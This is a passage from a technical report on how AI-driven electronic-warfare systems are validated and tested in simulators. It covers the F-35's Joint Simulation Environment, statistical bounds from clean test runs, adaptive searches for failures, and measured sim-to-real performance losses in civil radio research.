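If the real receiver takes four seconds to identify a radar and the twin takes two, the final outputs show that something is wrong but not where. Engineers might then find that the real receiver produced fewer PDWs and that its I/Q samples, unlike the twin's, contain distortion from a powerful transmitter nearby. The fault would therefore lie in the model of the analogue front end, and the deinterleaver and classifier would need no adjustment. Other possible causes listed by Zurn and Arndt are the playback equipment, the model of the environment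 and errors in copying the receiver's software.

Replaying a recorded signal alone tests only the simulator's model of the receiver. The signal has already travelled through real air and bounced off real hills, so the simulator doesn't use its propagation model. To test that model, engineers must enter the logged positions and threat activity into the scenario generator, let the simulator calculate the signal, and compare the result with the recording. This requires accurate range logs, which may not exist. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* recommends buying mobile instruments to record what radars, radios and jammers transmit during a test, so that analysts can reconstruct the signals afterwards.

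Component checks are also necessary because errors can cancel. If the simulated signals are too clean and the simulated receiver is too insensitive, the twin may still detect radars at the right distance in the test. In heavier interference the two errors might no longer cancel, and the twin would fail because of errors that the earlier comparison of final outputs had missed.

Under the DoD manual, engineers can't validate the twin with a flight they used to correct it in step 5, so they need to keep some flights in reserve. The method suits receivers better than jammers, because a recorded radar cannot react to anything new that the twin transmits.

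### What a few live trials can establish

Suppose a simulator predicts that a receiver will identify 90% of radars correctly in certain conditions. The prediction comes from many thousands of simulated trials, so its random error is negligible. The receiver then identifies 12 of 15 radars correctly, or 80%, in live trials under the same conditions.

This result is consistent with the simulator's prediction, since a receiver with a true rate of 90% would still score 12 or fewer in about 18% of such test series. But a much worse receiver could also have produced it. A receiver with a true rate of 60% would score 12 or more about 9% of the time. The exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 52% to 96%, so the result is also consistent with a receiver that misidentifies almost half the radars it meets.

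| Live result | Share correct | Exact 95% interval | Compatible with a prediction of 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 29% to 100% | Yes |
| 12 of 15 | 80% | 52% to 96% | Yes |
| 120 of 150 | 80% | 73% to 86% | No |

With ten times as many trials, the same 80% would be evidence against the simulator. A report that live tests "found no significant difference" may therefore mean only that the testers flew too few trials to find one. The top row matters if the 15 trials are split evenly across five types of radar, because each type then has only three trials, and even a perfect score is weak evidence about that type.

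A power analysis would have shown this before the flight tests. If the testers reject the simulator when the receiver gets 10 or fewer right, they would wrongly reject an accurate simulator only about 1% of the time. But if the receiver's true rate were 70%, 20 points below the prediction, they would still accept the simulator 52% of the time.

More simulated runs cannot fix this, since the uncertainty comes from the live trials. Engineers can learn more from each flight by recreating the 15 live trials in the simulator one by one and checking whether the simulated receiver fails on the same ones. If the real receiver missed trials 3, 8 and 11 while the simulated one missed only 5 and 14, the totals would be similar, but the two would disagree on a third of the trials. Engineers can also compare measured quantities, such as the time to identification or the error in frequency, which contain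 more information than a right-or-wrong result.

Every flight also yields thousands of pulses for checking the early components. But these pulses share the same weather, equipment and flight path, so they provide far less evidence than thousands of independent trials would.

### The Joint Simulation Environment

The JSE is the best-documented high-fidelity simulator used in operational testing, though much of the documentation is classified. The aircraft it simulates have extensive EW equipment, but the tests were of piloted fighters, not AI decision-makers.

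The F-35's missions include attacks in heavily defended areas, so to test it fairly the military needed to set it against as many modern air defences as a major opponent would field. DOT&E says the main US ranges cannot host such tests, both for security reasons and because they lack threats that are complex and dense enough. The JSE puts pilots in networked cockpits and simulates the sensors, aircraft and threats around them. Its model of the F-35 is called "F-35-in-a-Box".

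Before full-rate production, the F-35 had to complete 64 scored missions in the JSE against modern, fielded threats. Defense Daily's *F-35 Completes Joint Simulation Environment Testing* reports that the missions were due to finish in September 2020. They ended on 21 September 2023.

Validation had to come first. According to the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center (AFOTEC), schedule delays continued until late 2022, when the F-35's operational test team recommended a "non-traditional" approach to verification, validation and accreditation. Members of the team joined the validation work and took over management of the whole JSE programme, which AFOTEC says sped up the process. The executive committee for the F-35's operational test accredited the JSE on 1 September 2023, and pilots flew the last of the scored missions 20 days later.

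The test team's involvement was probably an advantage, because it knew better than anyone what the simulator had to do. But after years of delay the team also needed the simulator to be accredited, and it had a large part in producing the evidence for that. AFOTEC's account doesn't give the acceptance criteria, error figures or number of live flights. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* records that DOT&E delivered a classified report in February 2024 and that the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March. The public knows that the JSE passed, but not how closely it matched the real aircraft or where it matched worst.

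The JSE also has a validation problem that a change of management could not solve. The F-35 needed the JSE because no range could provide a dense enough threat, so there was no live data from such a threat to compare it with. Testers could compare single sensors, single emitters and smaller engagements with real flights, but they had to infer that the combination would behave realistically. The DoD manual, written later, permits validation in parts but warns that accredited models can produce wrong results when connected. AFOTEC describes the JSE as a supplement to open-air testing, and the F-35's final assessment drew on both.

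The 2023 accreditation covered one version of the aircraft. For the next round of tests, engineers must validate a new F-35-in-a-Box that matches software release 30R08. DOT&E's fiscal 2024 report gave fiscal 2026 as the date for this accreditation. A year later, DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* gave a date of early fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. It listed accreditation at a second site, in Nevada, to follow by September 2027.

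DOT&E released that later report in March 2026 as part of a set that also lists several shortages in the JSE. The JSE needs more friendly and enemy platforms, more emitters and more types of weapon before it can represent the first night of a war against a major power. It also needs to represent cyberattacks. DOT&E assesses that adversaries are developing weapons faster than anyone can produce validated high-fidelity models of them.

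The F-35 programme had contracted for only one delivery of F-35-in-a-Box after the release planned for 2026. DOT&E called this unacceptable and wants a new model for every capability release. The planned upgrades include new EW functions, so without enough models the aircraft could receive EW software untested in a dense simulated environment. Most test missions with real aircraft require eight fully equipped F-35s. The programme must modify about 12 to have eight available, but funding and contract delays have made this difficult. Fewer instrumented flights also mean less data for validating the simulator.

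DOT&E's *F-22A* reports that the F-22 operational test aircraft lack working instruments to calculate during a flight whether a simulated shot would have hit. No F-22 operational test has used such instruments, so DOT&E judged the testing of the aircraft's effectiveness inadequate. The Air Force needs data from these instruments to validate the F-22 model in the JSE, and it needs the JSE to test a major sensor upgrade. The Air Force had not funded a model of the upgraded sensors, and DOT&E warned that necessary improvements to the JSE might also arrive too late.

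### What an AI decision-maker would add

The committee accredited the JSE for evaluating an aircraft with a pilot in the cockpit. Using it to evaluate an AI that identifies signals or chooses jamming would be a new intended use, so under DoD's rules the test agency would have to review whether the old evidence still applied. Some of it should, because flight paths, missile performance and threat positions matter in the same way whoever makes the decisions.

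The evidence about signals is less likely to carry over. A pilot acts on symbols and warnings on a display, so if the right threat appears at the right time, it matters little whether the simulator calculated the waveform or looked up the result. A learned recogniser works on the waveform itself, so testers would have to compare simulated and recorded I/Q samples in the features the recogniser uses. In practice, they could play recordings and their simulated equivalents into the recogniser and look for changes in its outputs or confidence.

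Pilots have also flown real aircraft, and many would notice if a simulated radar behaved oddly. An AI trained in the simulator has no such background. If the simulated radar loses its target too easily, a jammer that learns will come to rely on this, and a test in the same simulator will count the mistake as success. Testers would need at least a separate simulator with different assumptions, and preferably live data not used in training.

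Range recordings are already scarce, and engineers want them to build the simulator, to train the network and to validate both. DoD's rule against validating a model with its own training data applies to the simulator, but the same logic applies to the system under test. Engineers would have to reserve whole flights for validation, and preferably whole types of emitter, because neighbouring pulses from one flight are nearly identical and a random split would put them in both the training and validation sets.

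Conclusions about untested conditions are also harder to justify. If a simulator is accurate at 30 km and 60 km, the laws of propagation give good reason to trust its signal strength at 45 km. No comparable law governs a neural network's decisions between two tested points. A small error in the signal may cause a large error in the decision, so the simulator must be accurate at many more points.

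Updates would come more often too, because cognitive EW components need regular retraining. F-35 software release 30R08 needed at least 13 iterations instead of the planned three, and the simulator's version of it was still awaiting accreditation two years after integration began. Retraining leaves the validated signals as realistic as before, but the new network may depend on features that the old one ignored and that nobody compared with real signals. After each retraining, engineers would at least have to replay the reserved flights through both the fielded receiver and its twin and confirm that they still make the same decisions.

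## What do simulated tests show about an AI system's predictability?

Once a test agency has accepted a simulator, engineers can run an AI system through thousands of scenarios. The results show how often the system succeeded, but this accuracy score measures only its effectiveness. Engineers can also use the simulator to assess how predictable the system is, though this takes extra work.

### Four testable properties

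Testers can divide predictability into four properties and check each one separately.

| Property | Meaning | Test in a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same input gives the same output | Replay identical inputs from the same starting state |
| Smoothness | Small input changes cause small output changes | Alter a signal slightly and compare the outputs |
| Boundedness | Behaviour stays within stated limits | Look for any run that breaks a written limit |
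| Forecastability | Testers can forecast results in untested conditions | Write down a forecast, run the new conditions and compare |

Passing all four tests does not show that a system is effective, since a jammer that never transmits would pass them and protect nobody. A recogniser that labels 98% of signals correctly can be effective without being predictable. If nobody can say which 2% it will get wrong, an aircrew does not know when to doubt it.

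A high score on simulated tests can reveal little about an AI system's smoothness, because it shows how the system handled the test signals but not how small a change to them would have caused an error. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) reports tests of AI classifiers of radar jamming on simulated signals, which the researchers used because data from real engagements are classified. On the subset they chose for adversarial testing, every classifier scored above 98% and six scored 100%. The researchers used these scores only as a baseline before altering the signals.

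To test an AI system's repeatability, testers first have to separate the effects of its software from those of its surroundings. Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019), in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, ran one simulated scenario three times. The vehicle succeeded in one run, stayed safe but failed its mission in another, and completed the mission but broke a safety rule in the third. The differences came mainly from errors in the vehicle's estimate of its own position, while its decision-making was stable. For an EW receiver, testers can save the exact samples that reach the AI component and play them back. If the output still varies, the cause is in the software, perhaps a random choice or a memory of earlier signals.

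Every classifier has to switch abruptly from one label to another somewhere, and other decisions have similar jumps. In a second example from Mullins and colleagues, moving an obstacle from 0.80 to 0.79 on a scaled map turned a collision into a safe retreat. Testers therefore need to know where the jumps occur and whether they make sense. A recogniser can reasonably change the label when a signal is halfway between a chirp and a coded pulse, but a change between two nearly identical chirps is a warning sign.

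Boundedness is the property that engineers can most easily impose from outside the AI. For example, a conventional filter after the AI could block any transmission in a band that friendly radios use. The filter would also need testing. If the AI keeps selecting a blocked frequency, the jammer stays within its limits but transmits nothing.

Forecastability is the hardest property to establish, because a forecast needs either a smooth response or a good understanding of the system. A blog summary, *A Digital Engineering Approach to Testing Modern AI and Complex Systems* (2025), describes an example from AI-driven ground-surveillance radar, a related military technology. US Air Force and industry researchers first tested their detectors on 5,000 simulated radar images. When they roughly quadrupled the power of the background clutter (an increase of 6 decibels), performance fell significantly,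 so they doubled the antenna array in both dimensions. This account is second-hand and doesn't give the size of the drop, but it suggests a forecast based on the first 5,000 images alone would have been too optimistic.

### Too many cases to test

In 2020 and 2021, the Georgia Tech Research Institute ran a five-session working group on testing cognitive EW, under contract to DOT&E. AI researchers, military testers and staff who buy and maintain equipment took part. According to Zurn and Arndt, the group's main concerns were:

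- the huge number of cases to cover
- unfamiliar measures of quality, such as robustness and stability
- deliberate manipulation of the data an AI receives
- the need for assurance cases, which are structured arguments for fielding a system
- repeated cycles of training and testing
- the supply of suitable data

These findings concern AI-driven EW directly, but they are the judgement of specialists and not test results.

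Haigh's count of transceiver settings showed that testing every case is impossible, and the same is true of much smaller problems. If a scenario has 20 variables, such as the distance, power and pulse timing of several radars, and each has ten settings, there are 10^20 combinations. A simulator that completed a million scenarios a second would need about three million years to run them all. Testing a jammer involves even more cases, because its earlier actions affect what happens next.

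Testers normally deal with this through the design of experiments. They choose a few factors that should matter, test a planned selection of settings, and fit a curve to the results to predict what will happen at the settings they skipped. In *T&E of Cognitive EW* (Tate, 2020), a briefing for the working group's first workshop, David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses argued that this is not enough for systems with autonomous functions, because testers do not know all the relevant factors and cannot assume a smooth response everywhere.

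Suppose testers try a waveform recogniser on pulse widths of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 microseconds, and it labels every pulse correctly. A curve fitted to these results would predict success at all the widths in between. But the network might fail between 6.2 and 6.4 microseconds, perhaps because its training data contained few such pulses. To be sure of finding a weak spot that narrow, testers would need about 40 evenly spaced tests between 2 and 10 microseconds. If the weak spot were equally narrow in each of six variables, they would need about 40^6, or four billion tests.

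Tate still recommends designed experiments for finding out which factors matter. These experiments also suit quantities that follow smooth physical laws, such as signal strength.

As a compromise, testers can use combinatorial coverage, which requires every pair of settings to appear together in at least one test, instead of trying every combination of all 20 variables. The example above has 19,000 such pairs, and a few hundred well-chosen tests can include them all. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) describes DOT&E-sponsored research on such coverage metrics for neural networks that classify spectrograms, which are pictures of how a signal's frequencies change over time. Classifying spectrograms is similar to recognizing signals in EW.

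Testing every pair of settings would still miss a failure that needs three particular settings at once. It also covers only the variables on the designer's list. Zurn and Arndt suggest measuring coverage again at the input of each AI component. This helps because varied scenarios can still produce very similar inputs, for example if an earlier stage of the receiver discards all the weak pulses.

### Deciding whether the AI was right

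The working group also questioned whether testers could build an oracle for every case. Suppose an aircraft's jammer can counter only one radar at a time. A search radar has detected the aircraft, and a missile-guidance radar has just switched on. The AI jams the search radar, the guidance radar never locks on, and the aircraft returns safely.

If testers use survival as the oracle, the AI made the right decision, although the guidance radar may have failed to lock on by luck. The decision was wrong under a rule that guidance radars must be jammed first, even though jamming the search radar may have prevented the lock. Testers could ask an expert, but experts may disagree.

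In a simulator, testers can also rewind the scenario, force the jammer to choose the other radar, and repeat both versions with many random variations. Suppose the aircraft survives 93% of the runs after the AI's choice and 97% after the alternative. In that case, the AI made the worse decision, even though the aircraft survived the original run. Testers cannot make this comparison on an open-air range because they cannot repeat a flight exactly. However, the comparison is only as accurate as the simulated radars' reactions, and an opponent keeps its real radars' reactions secret.

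The correct answer can also be unclear in signal recognition. Zurn and Arndt's design includes a model that generates waveforms outside the parameters of known radars. If it produces a pulse halfway between two types, the label "unknown" might be correct, or either type might be acceptable. The designers have to decide this before the test, or they may be tempted to accept whatever the network outputs.

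Tate wants developers to write oracles early and to make them cover the system's internal behaviour, because a system can reach the right answer for a bad reason. He cites an analysis of a self-steering car whose neural network steered almost entirely by features other than the road surface. That may be a good way to steer, but an EW recogniser that identified radars by a quirk of the laboratory's signal generator would score well in the laboratory and fail in the field.

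Testing repeatability and smoothness requires much less judgement, since testers only compare the system's outputs with one another. For example, delaying every pulse by one second should leave the labels unchanged, whatever the correct labels are. Testers can therefore check both properties on many cases they could not score for effectiveness.

### Adaptive search for failures

If a system's failures are confined to small clusters of scenarios, random tests mostly cover cases that it handles easily. An adaptive search instead uses the results so far to choose the next scenario. Tate gave the working group the example of the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT), which the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory developed for autonomous vehicles.

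RAPT looks for performance boundaries, places where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in the result. Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017), in *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*, describe the method:

1. Engineers list the variables in the scenario and define how to score a run.
2. RAPT runs some simulations and fits a statistical model to the scores. The model estimates the score of any untested scenario and how uncertain that estimate is.
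3. RAPT chooses new scenarios where the estimated score changes steeply or the uncertainty is high, runs them and updates the model.
4. When the simulations are complete, RAPT groups the results by type of behaviour and finds neighbouring scenarios with different outcomes.

Engineers can then use their few field tests on these boundary cases. Mullins's dissertation, *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, reports that naval testing facilities use RAPT for underwater vehicles.

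The 2017 paper first tested the search on mathematical functions with known boundaries. RAPT covered nearly the whole boundary with less than half as many cases as Latin hypercube sampling, a standard way of spreading tests evenly. But it needed far more cases for three variables than for two, so adaptive search only reduces the coverage problem.

Random noise can also blur the boundary by making the same scenario succeed in one run and fail in the next. In the 2019 paper, RAPT spread its tests evenly when there was enough noise, just as the standard method does. Continuous measures, such as the vehicle's distance from its target, gave much clearer boundaries than pass or fail. EW testers could similarly record the time to identification or the classifier's confidence.

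Other methods look for failures that are also likely to happen. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes adaptive stress testing, in which a learning algorithm disturbs the simulation, for example by adding sensor noise. The algorithm earns a higher reward when it causes a failure with more probable disturbances. Researchers have used this method on a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system to find the most likely paths to a mid-air collision.

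Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied this method to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while noise distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. They compared adaptive stress testing with random testing and with a method that trains a generative model to produce dangerous noise patterns.

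| Method | Training runs | Evaluation runs | Share ending in collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | None | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% |
| Generative model | 1,000 | 300 | About 3% |

With random testing alone, the planner would have seemed never to fail in this scenario. Both adaptive methods deliberately concentrate on dangerous noise, so their collision rates don't estimate how often the truck would crash on a road. The collisions from adaptive stress testing were much alike and required very improbable noise. The generative model found fewer collisions (nine), but they were more likely and more varied. In four of them, the truck could not have braked in time whatever the planner did.

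A search may also find one kind of failure and miss another. In *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025), a search that used only the car's sideways displacement had difficulty finding a smaller group of solver failures, and one attempt took 472 simulations. A search that alternated between two measures found this group faster and more consistently.

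Some of the failures that a search finds may be caused by faults in the simulator. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by combining many simulated tests with a few on the system being assessed, which take more resources to run. The method learns where the simulated results are misleading and uses this to choose the next test on the system being assessed. In driving and robotics tasks, it found up to twice as many failures as the best competing method. In two of the four tasks, the system being assessed was itself a simulation, so those results don't show that the method works on real equipment.

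*SimFusion* (2026) applies a similar idea to automated driving, using both a low-fidelity and a high-fidelity simulator. On average, it found 2.1 times as many failures as the high-fidelity simulator alone. An EW laboratory could try this with a simulator that outputs pulse descriptor words (PDWs) as the low-fidelity system and hardware-in-the-loop testing as the high-fidelity one.

All these results come from vehicles and robots. A white paper, *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), proposes adapting a search tool used in driving tests to military drones, so that it searches for jamming or spoofing instead of collisions. The paper gives no results for this proposal, which concerns drones that face electronic attack, not the equipment that carries it out.

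### What a clean record proves

To estimate how rare failures are, testers have to go back to random sampling. They define a distribution of scenarios, meaning how often each kind should occur, and draw scenarios from it at random. Suppose the AI system completes n runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this clean record is:

(1 − p)^n

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. Solving the equation gives:

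p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 simulated runs with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, 3,000 runs without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. A single failure would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

The rule depends on several assumptions:

- The runs are independent. If engineers take 100 scenarios and run each with 30 tiny variations, they may have little more evidence than 100 runs would give, and the bound could be close to 3%.
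- The system stays the same. If a failure occurs in run 2,000 and engineers correct the software, they have to start counting again from zero.
- The oracle detects every failure. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles.
- Testers choose the number of runs in advance and report all of them.
- The scenarios come from the stated distribution. Runs from an adaptive search do not qualify unless analysts correct for how strongly the search favoured each scenario.

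Warner and colleagues' 2,000 random runs give an upper bound of 0.15% on the failure rate for one cut-in scenario with one assumed pattern of sensor noise. The adaptive results are consistent with this bound, because failures can exist and still be rarer than 0.15%.

Such a bound may also be too weak for the intended use. *Safety Cases* (2024) points out that an AI system usually meets many more inputs in service than in testing, so rare failures can first appear after deployment. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a fleet of receivers that identified 100,000 signals would make about 100 errors, even if the system had no failures in 3,000 runs.

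### When the field differs from the simulator

The 3/n rule says nothing about scenarios that the simulator's distribution leaves out. Analysts can describe the mismatch with the total variation distance. For any event, they compare its probability in the simulator with its probability in the field. The distance is the largest difference that any event can have:

d = max |P(A) − Q(A)|

P is the simulated distribution, Q is the field distribution, and A is any event, such as "the radar is of an unknown type". The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Here is a simple example:

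| Encounter | Share in simulator | Share in field |
|---|---|---|
| Known radar, normal mode | 90% | 85% |
| Known radar, rare mode | 10% | 10% |
| Unknown radar | 0% | 5% |

The largest difference is five percentage points, so d is 0.05. A failure is also an event, so its probability can differ by at most d:

field failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + d

With a simulated bound of 0.1% and a distance of 0.05, the field bound is 5.1%. The AI in the example could reach this rate. Suppose it fails in 1% of encounters with rare modes, which gives an overall failure rate of 0.1% in the simulator. If it also fails in every encounter with an unknown radar, its field failure rate is 0.1% + 5% = 5.1%.

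More simulated runs would barely lower the field bound. Three million clean runs would reduce the simulated bound to 0.0001%, but the field bound would still be just over 5%. The testers would need to add unknown radars to the simulator or learn more about how often crews meet them.

This calculation assumes that the same system fails in the same encounters in the simulator and in the field. If simulated signals differ from real ones in ways that affect the AI, the analysts have to compare complete signals, and the distance may be much larger. They can gauge this distance, d, by how well a detector can tell real signals from simulated ones. If half the samples are real and half are simulated, the best possible detector is right with probability (1 + d)/2. At a distance of 0.05, it is right only 52.5% of the time. If a detector is right 90% of the time, the distance is at least 0.8, and the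 bound is almost useless.

A large distance does not mean that the system will fail, because the detector might rely on a trace of the signal generator that has no effect on the AI under test. Analysts could leave that trace out of the comparison and get a smaller distance, but they would have to show that it does not affect the AI.

Testers can remove part of the uncertainty by sampling each kind of encounter separately. With 3,000 clean runs for normal modes and 3,000 for rare modes, the 0.1% bound applies to each. How often the two occur then matters much less, though the confidence that both bounds hold may be as low as 90%. Separate sampling doesn't reduce the uncertainty about kinds of encounter that nobody has thought to include.

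Nobody has a reliable field distribution for a future war, so the figure of 0.05 is only an illustration. The opponent also influences the distribution and can seek out encounters in which the AI fails. A bound based on a guessed distance can show what the testers have assumed, but it cannot replace field data.

### Retesting after the system learns

A clean record in simulated tests applies only to the version tested, so strictly the count of clean runs restarts at zero when engineers retrain the system. Retraining a recogniser to handle a new radar may change how it identifies old ones, because it uses the same weights for both.

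Engineers can recover some of the earlier evidence by giving the old and new versions the same inputs. The new version can fail where the old one succeeded only if their outputs differ, so:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of disagreement

Suppose the old version's error rate had an upper bound of 0.1%, and the two versions agree on 3,000 fresh random scenarios. By the 3/n rule, the disagreement rate is also at most 0.1%, so the new version's error rate is at most 0.2%, with confidence of at least 90%. This comparison needs no oracle. But engineers retrain a system to change its behavior in some cases, and those cases need new tests with an oracle. The bound also grows with each update, so an occasional full test is still necessary.

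Fresh scenarios are important because engineers who use the same test set after every update, and keep the version that scores best, gradually fit the system to that set. A fixed regression set is useful for catching old faults that return, but its results are poor evidence of how the system will behave in new conditions.

If each scenario lasts ten minutes and runs in real time, 3,000 scenarios take 500 hours, or about three weeks. A laboratory that updates its software every week would need three test rigs running day and night. Zurn and Arndt argue that the traditional sequence of coding, testing and fielding is inadequate for AI systems that need regular retraining. Freeman and colleagues expect programmes to revisit later test stages, such as tests of the whole system, without first repeating extensive tests of the model. This would save time but make a fault in the model harder to trace.

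If a system learns during a mission, nobody can retest it before its next decision. Tate argues that such systems need regular regression tests and models that predict how learning might change their behaviour. In operational testing, testers have traditionally assessed a system as it is at the time, but they would now have to assess how it might change.

They could do this by simulating complete deployments, in each of which the system would start from its delivered state, learn from a different sequence of signals and be checked at the end. Decisions within a deployment are not independent, since each can affect what the system learns, so the whole deployment counts as one run under the 3/n rule. Testers would need 3,000 deployments without a failure to reach a bound of 0.1% on the share that end badly. If each deployment lasted ten hours, even a simulator running ten times faster than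 real time would take 3,000 hours, or about four months on a single machine.

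## How much performance is lost when a model trained on simulated signals meets real ones?

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a system's performance in simulation and in the real world. Most public measurements of it come from civil radio research on Wi-Fi, mobile networks and communications signals. The measured values do not apply to military systems, which use different receivers, encounter different signals and face opponents who try to make them fail. The causes are more general, because amplifiers distort signals and buildings reflect them in both civil and military settings.

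Researchers measure the loss in two ways. Some test one model on simulated signals and then on real ones, and report how far its score falls. Part of that drop may occur because the real signals are harder to classify. Others train one model on simulated signals and another on real recordings, then test both on the same real signals. The difference between the two scores shows more directly how much performance is lost by training on simulated signals.

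### Interference added at the wrong point

A Wi-Fi receiver continually estimates how the path from the transmitter has changed a signal's strength and phase in several dozen narrow frequency bands, or subcarriers. These estimates, known as channel state information, depend on the surroundings, so researchers train software to detect people, movement or jamming from them. Recording real jamming requires a controlled site and permission to transmit, so researchers often simulate it by adding random noise to a clean recording of the estimates.

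*CSI Simulation* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) compared this shortcut with real jamming and found that it badly misrepresents what a receiver reports. The main reason is automatic gain control, a circuit that lowers the receiver's amplification when total incoming power rises, so the signal stays within the digital converter's range.

If a signal arrives with one unit of power and a jammer adds three, the total power quadruples, so an ideal gain control halves the amplitude of both the signal and the jamming in the receiver's output. Adding noise to a stored channel estimate does not reproduce this effect and leaves the wanted signal at full amplitude. Adjusting the noise level does not help, because the gain control scales the signal itself. Filters and the digital converter also distort the signal, though this mattered less at the power levels in these tests.

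Additive noise is a valid model at the antenna, before the receiver processes the signal. A simulator that combines the signals there and then models the gain control avoids the error. Zurn and Arndt's software twin bypasses the analogue front end, so its builders would have to add the gain control.

For the experiment, Bouferroum and colleagues used a small Wi-Fi access point, six inexpensive receivers and a software-defined radio that transmitted constant noise as the jammer. One receiver stood in a quiet room and five in a busy laboratory. They measured the mismatch in amplitude with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that the values in one distribution must move to match the other. In the quiet room, additive noise scored 3.09, even though they had set its level from the measured rise in power. Their own correction scored 0.39. It needs a clean and a jammed recording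 from the same receiver, and works as follows:

1. For each subcarrier, replace every clean amplitude with the jammed amplitude at the same percentile.
2. Estimate from the jammed recording how strongly amplitudes persist from one moment to the next, and how closely the subcarriers rise and fall together.
3. Rearrange the new amplitudes so that they follow the same patterns.

The researchers then trained five types of classifier to detect jamming and tested them on real jamming at the lowest power they had used in the laboratory. The scores below are the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random jammed sample above a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5.

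| Jamming data used for training | Mean AUC on real jamming |
|---|---|
| Additive noise | 0.522 |
| Amplitudes scaled by the measured power change, plus noise | 0.826 |
| The same, with realistic correlation between subcarriers | 0.824 |
| Full correction | 0.904 |
| Real recordings | 0.967 |

With additive noise, three of the five classifiers had an AUC below 0.5. Their training data contained larger changes in amplitude than the real receivers produce, which put their decision boundaries in the wrong place. Bouferroum and colleagues describe the full correction as recovering 93% of the performance of real training data. That figure is a ratio of two AUCs, so it overstates the recovery, because guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. The correction closed about 86% of the gap in AUC between training with additive noise and training on real recordings.

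Realistic correlation between subcarriers did not affect detection, because the classifiers used only the average amplitude of each subcarrier. It did cut the simulator's overall error in the quiet room from 4.83 to 0.73. Most of the 89% reduction in the overall fidelity gap claimed for the full correction also comes from this correlation, so that figure is a poor guide to detection performance. An overall fidelity score can therefore improve greatly without helping the AI system under test.

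The correction also failed on receivers outside its calibration data. When the researchers left one laboratory receiver out of that data and then simulated it, the overall error rose from 1.30 to 5.82, slightly worse than the error with additive noise on any single receiver. Gain control depends on the total power at each position, so every new position needs its own 15-minute pair of recordings. A military laboratory could make these recordings with its own jammers, but probably not with an opponent's.

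### From 25 metres to 184

Bouferroum and colleagues also cite a large loss of accuracy in positioning, reported by Manukyan, Mkrtchyan and colleagues (2026) in *Bridging the Sim-to-real Gap in RF Localization with Large-Scale Synthetic Pretraining*. The neural networks in that paper were trained to estimate a receiver's position from the signals of nearby mobile-network base stations. This is a civil task, though it could replace satellite navigation where GPS is unavailable. The real data were measured in Rome, and the simulated data came from Sionna, a ray-tracing program that calculates how signals reflect from buildings. Models with an error of 25 m on simulated data had an error of 184 m on real data.

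The simulated data were still useful. Training on them first and then on real measurements cut the error on real measurements from 323 m to 162 m. A set of 53,000 simulated samples calibrated to real base stations worked better than 274,000 uncalibrated ones. The researchers have published both the real and the simulated data as the *RF-Loc-Sim2Real Dataset Export*, so others can check the result.

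*On the Physical Plausibility and Distribution Alignment for Sim-to-Real RF Positioning* (Saribekyan, Manukyan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by members of the same team, qualifies the first paper's results. The first paper separated training and test samples by the position of the receiver, but each sample is a square of map, so a training square near the border could overlap the test streets. With a stricter division, simulated data brought large gains on streets that the real training data covered, but smaller and less consistent gains on unseen streets. The follow-up gives the looser division as one likely reason for the earlier, better results.

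Saribekyan and colleagues attribute much of the sim-to-real gap to errors in the simulated signal strengths. Even after they adjusted each base station to fit the measurements, the simulated strengths typically differed from the measured ones by about 31 decibels, a factor of more than 1,000 in power. Possible causes include propagation effects that Sionna does not model, errors in the building map, unknown wall materials and incorrect antenna records. *On the Limitations of Ray-Tracing for Learning-Based RF Tasks in Urban Environments* (Manukyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2025) had already compared the simulator with measurements in a dense urban area, and Saribekyan and colleagues cite it as evidence that the position and set-up of base stations strongly affect the results.

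### Emulated jamming and jamming over the air

If an emulator uses real radios, their gain controls and converters affect the signals as they would outside the laboratory. In *eSWORD*, Robinson, Bonati and colleagues (2023) tested this approach for conventional electronic attack. They added a jammer to Colosseum, the network emulator described earlier, which emulated a cellular network of 49 nodes. The jammer ran METEOR, threat-emulation software from the research organisation MITRE.

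To compare the emulator with real radios, Robinson and colleagues set up a transmitter, a receiver and a jammer in an office, with the jammer using the same type of narrowband signal. In a 15-second test, the jammer turned on after about three seconds and turned off at ten. Throughput fell by almost 60% over the air. In the emulator, it fell by 40% within the first second and then kept falling to a similar level. Both links recovered quickly once the jamming stopped. Robinson and colleagues report 75% to 98% agreement in throughput, so the "up to 98%" in their summary is the best case.

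eSWORD attributes the slower fall in the emulator to different distances between the nodes. The slower fall would matter little in a test of whether jamming disrupts a network, but it could mislead a jammer that learns. If the jammer judged each action by what happened within a second, the same action would earn a lower score in the emulator than in the office. eSWORD compared network behaviour and did not test a learned model, so it can't show how large that effect would be.

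### Recent results in signal classification

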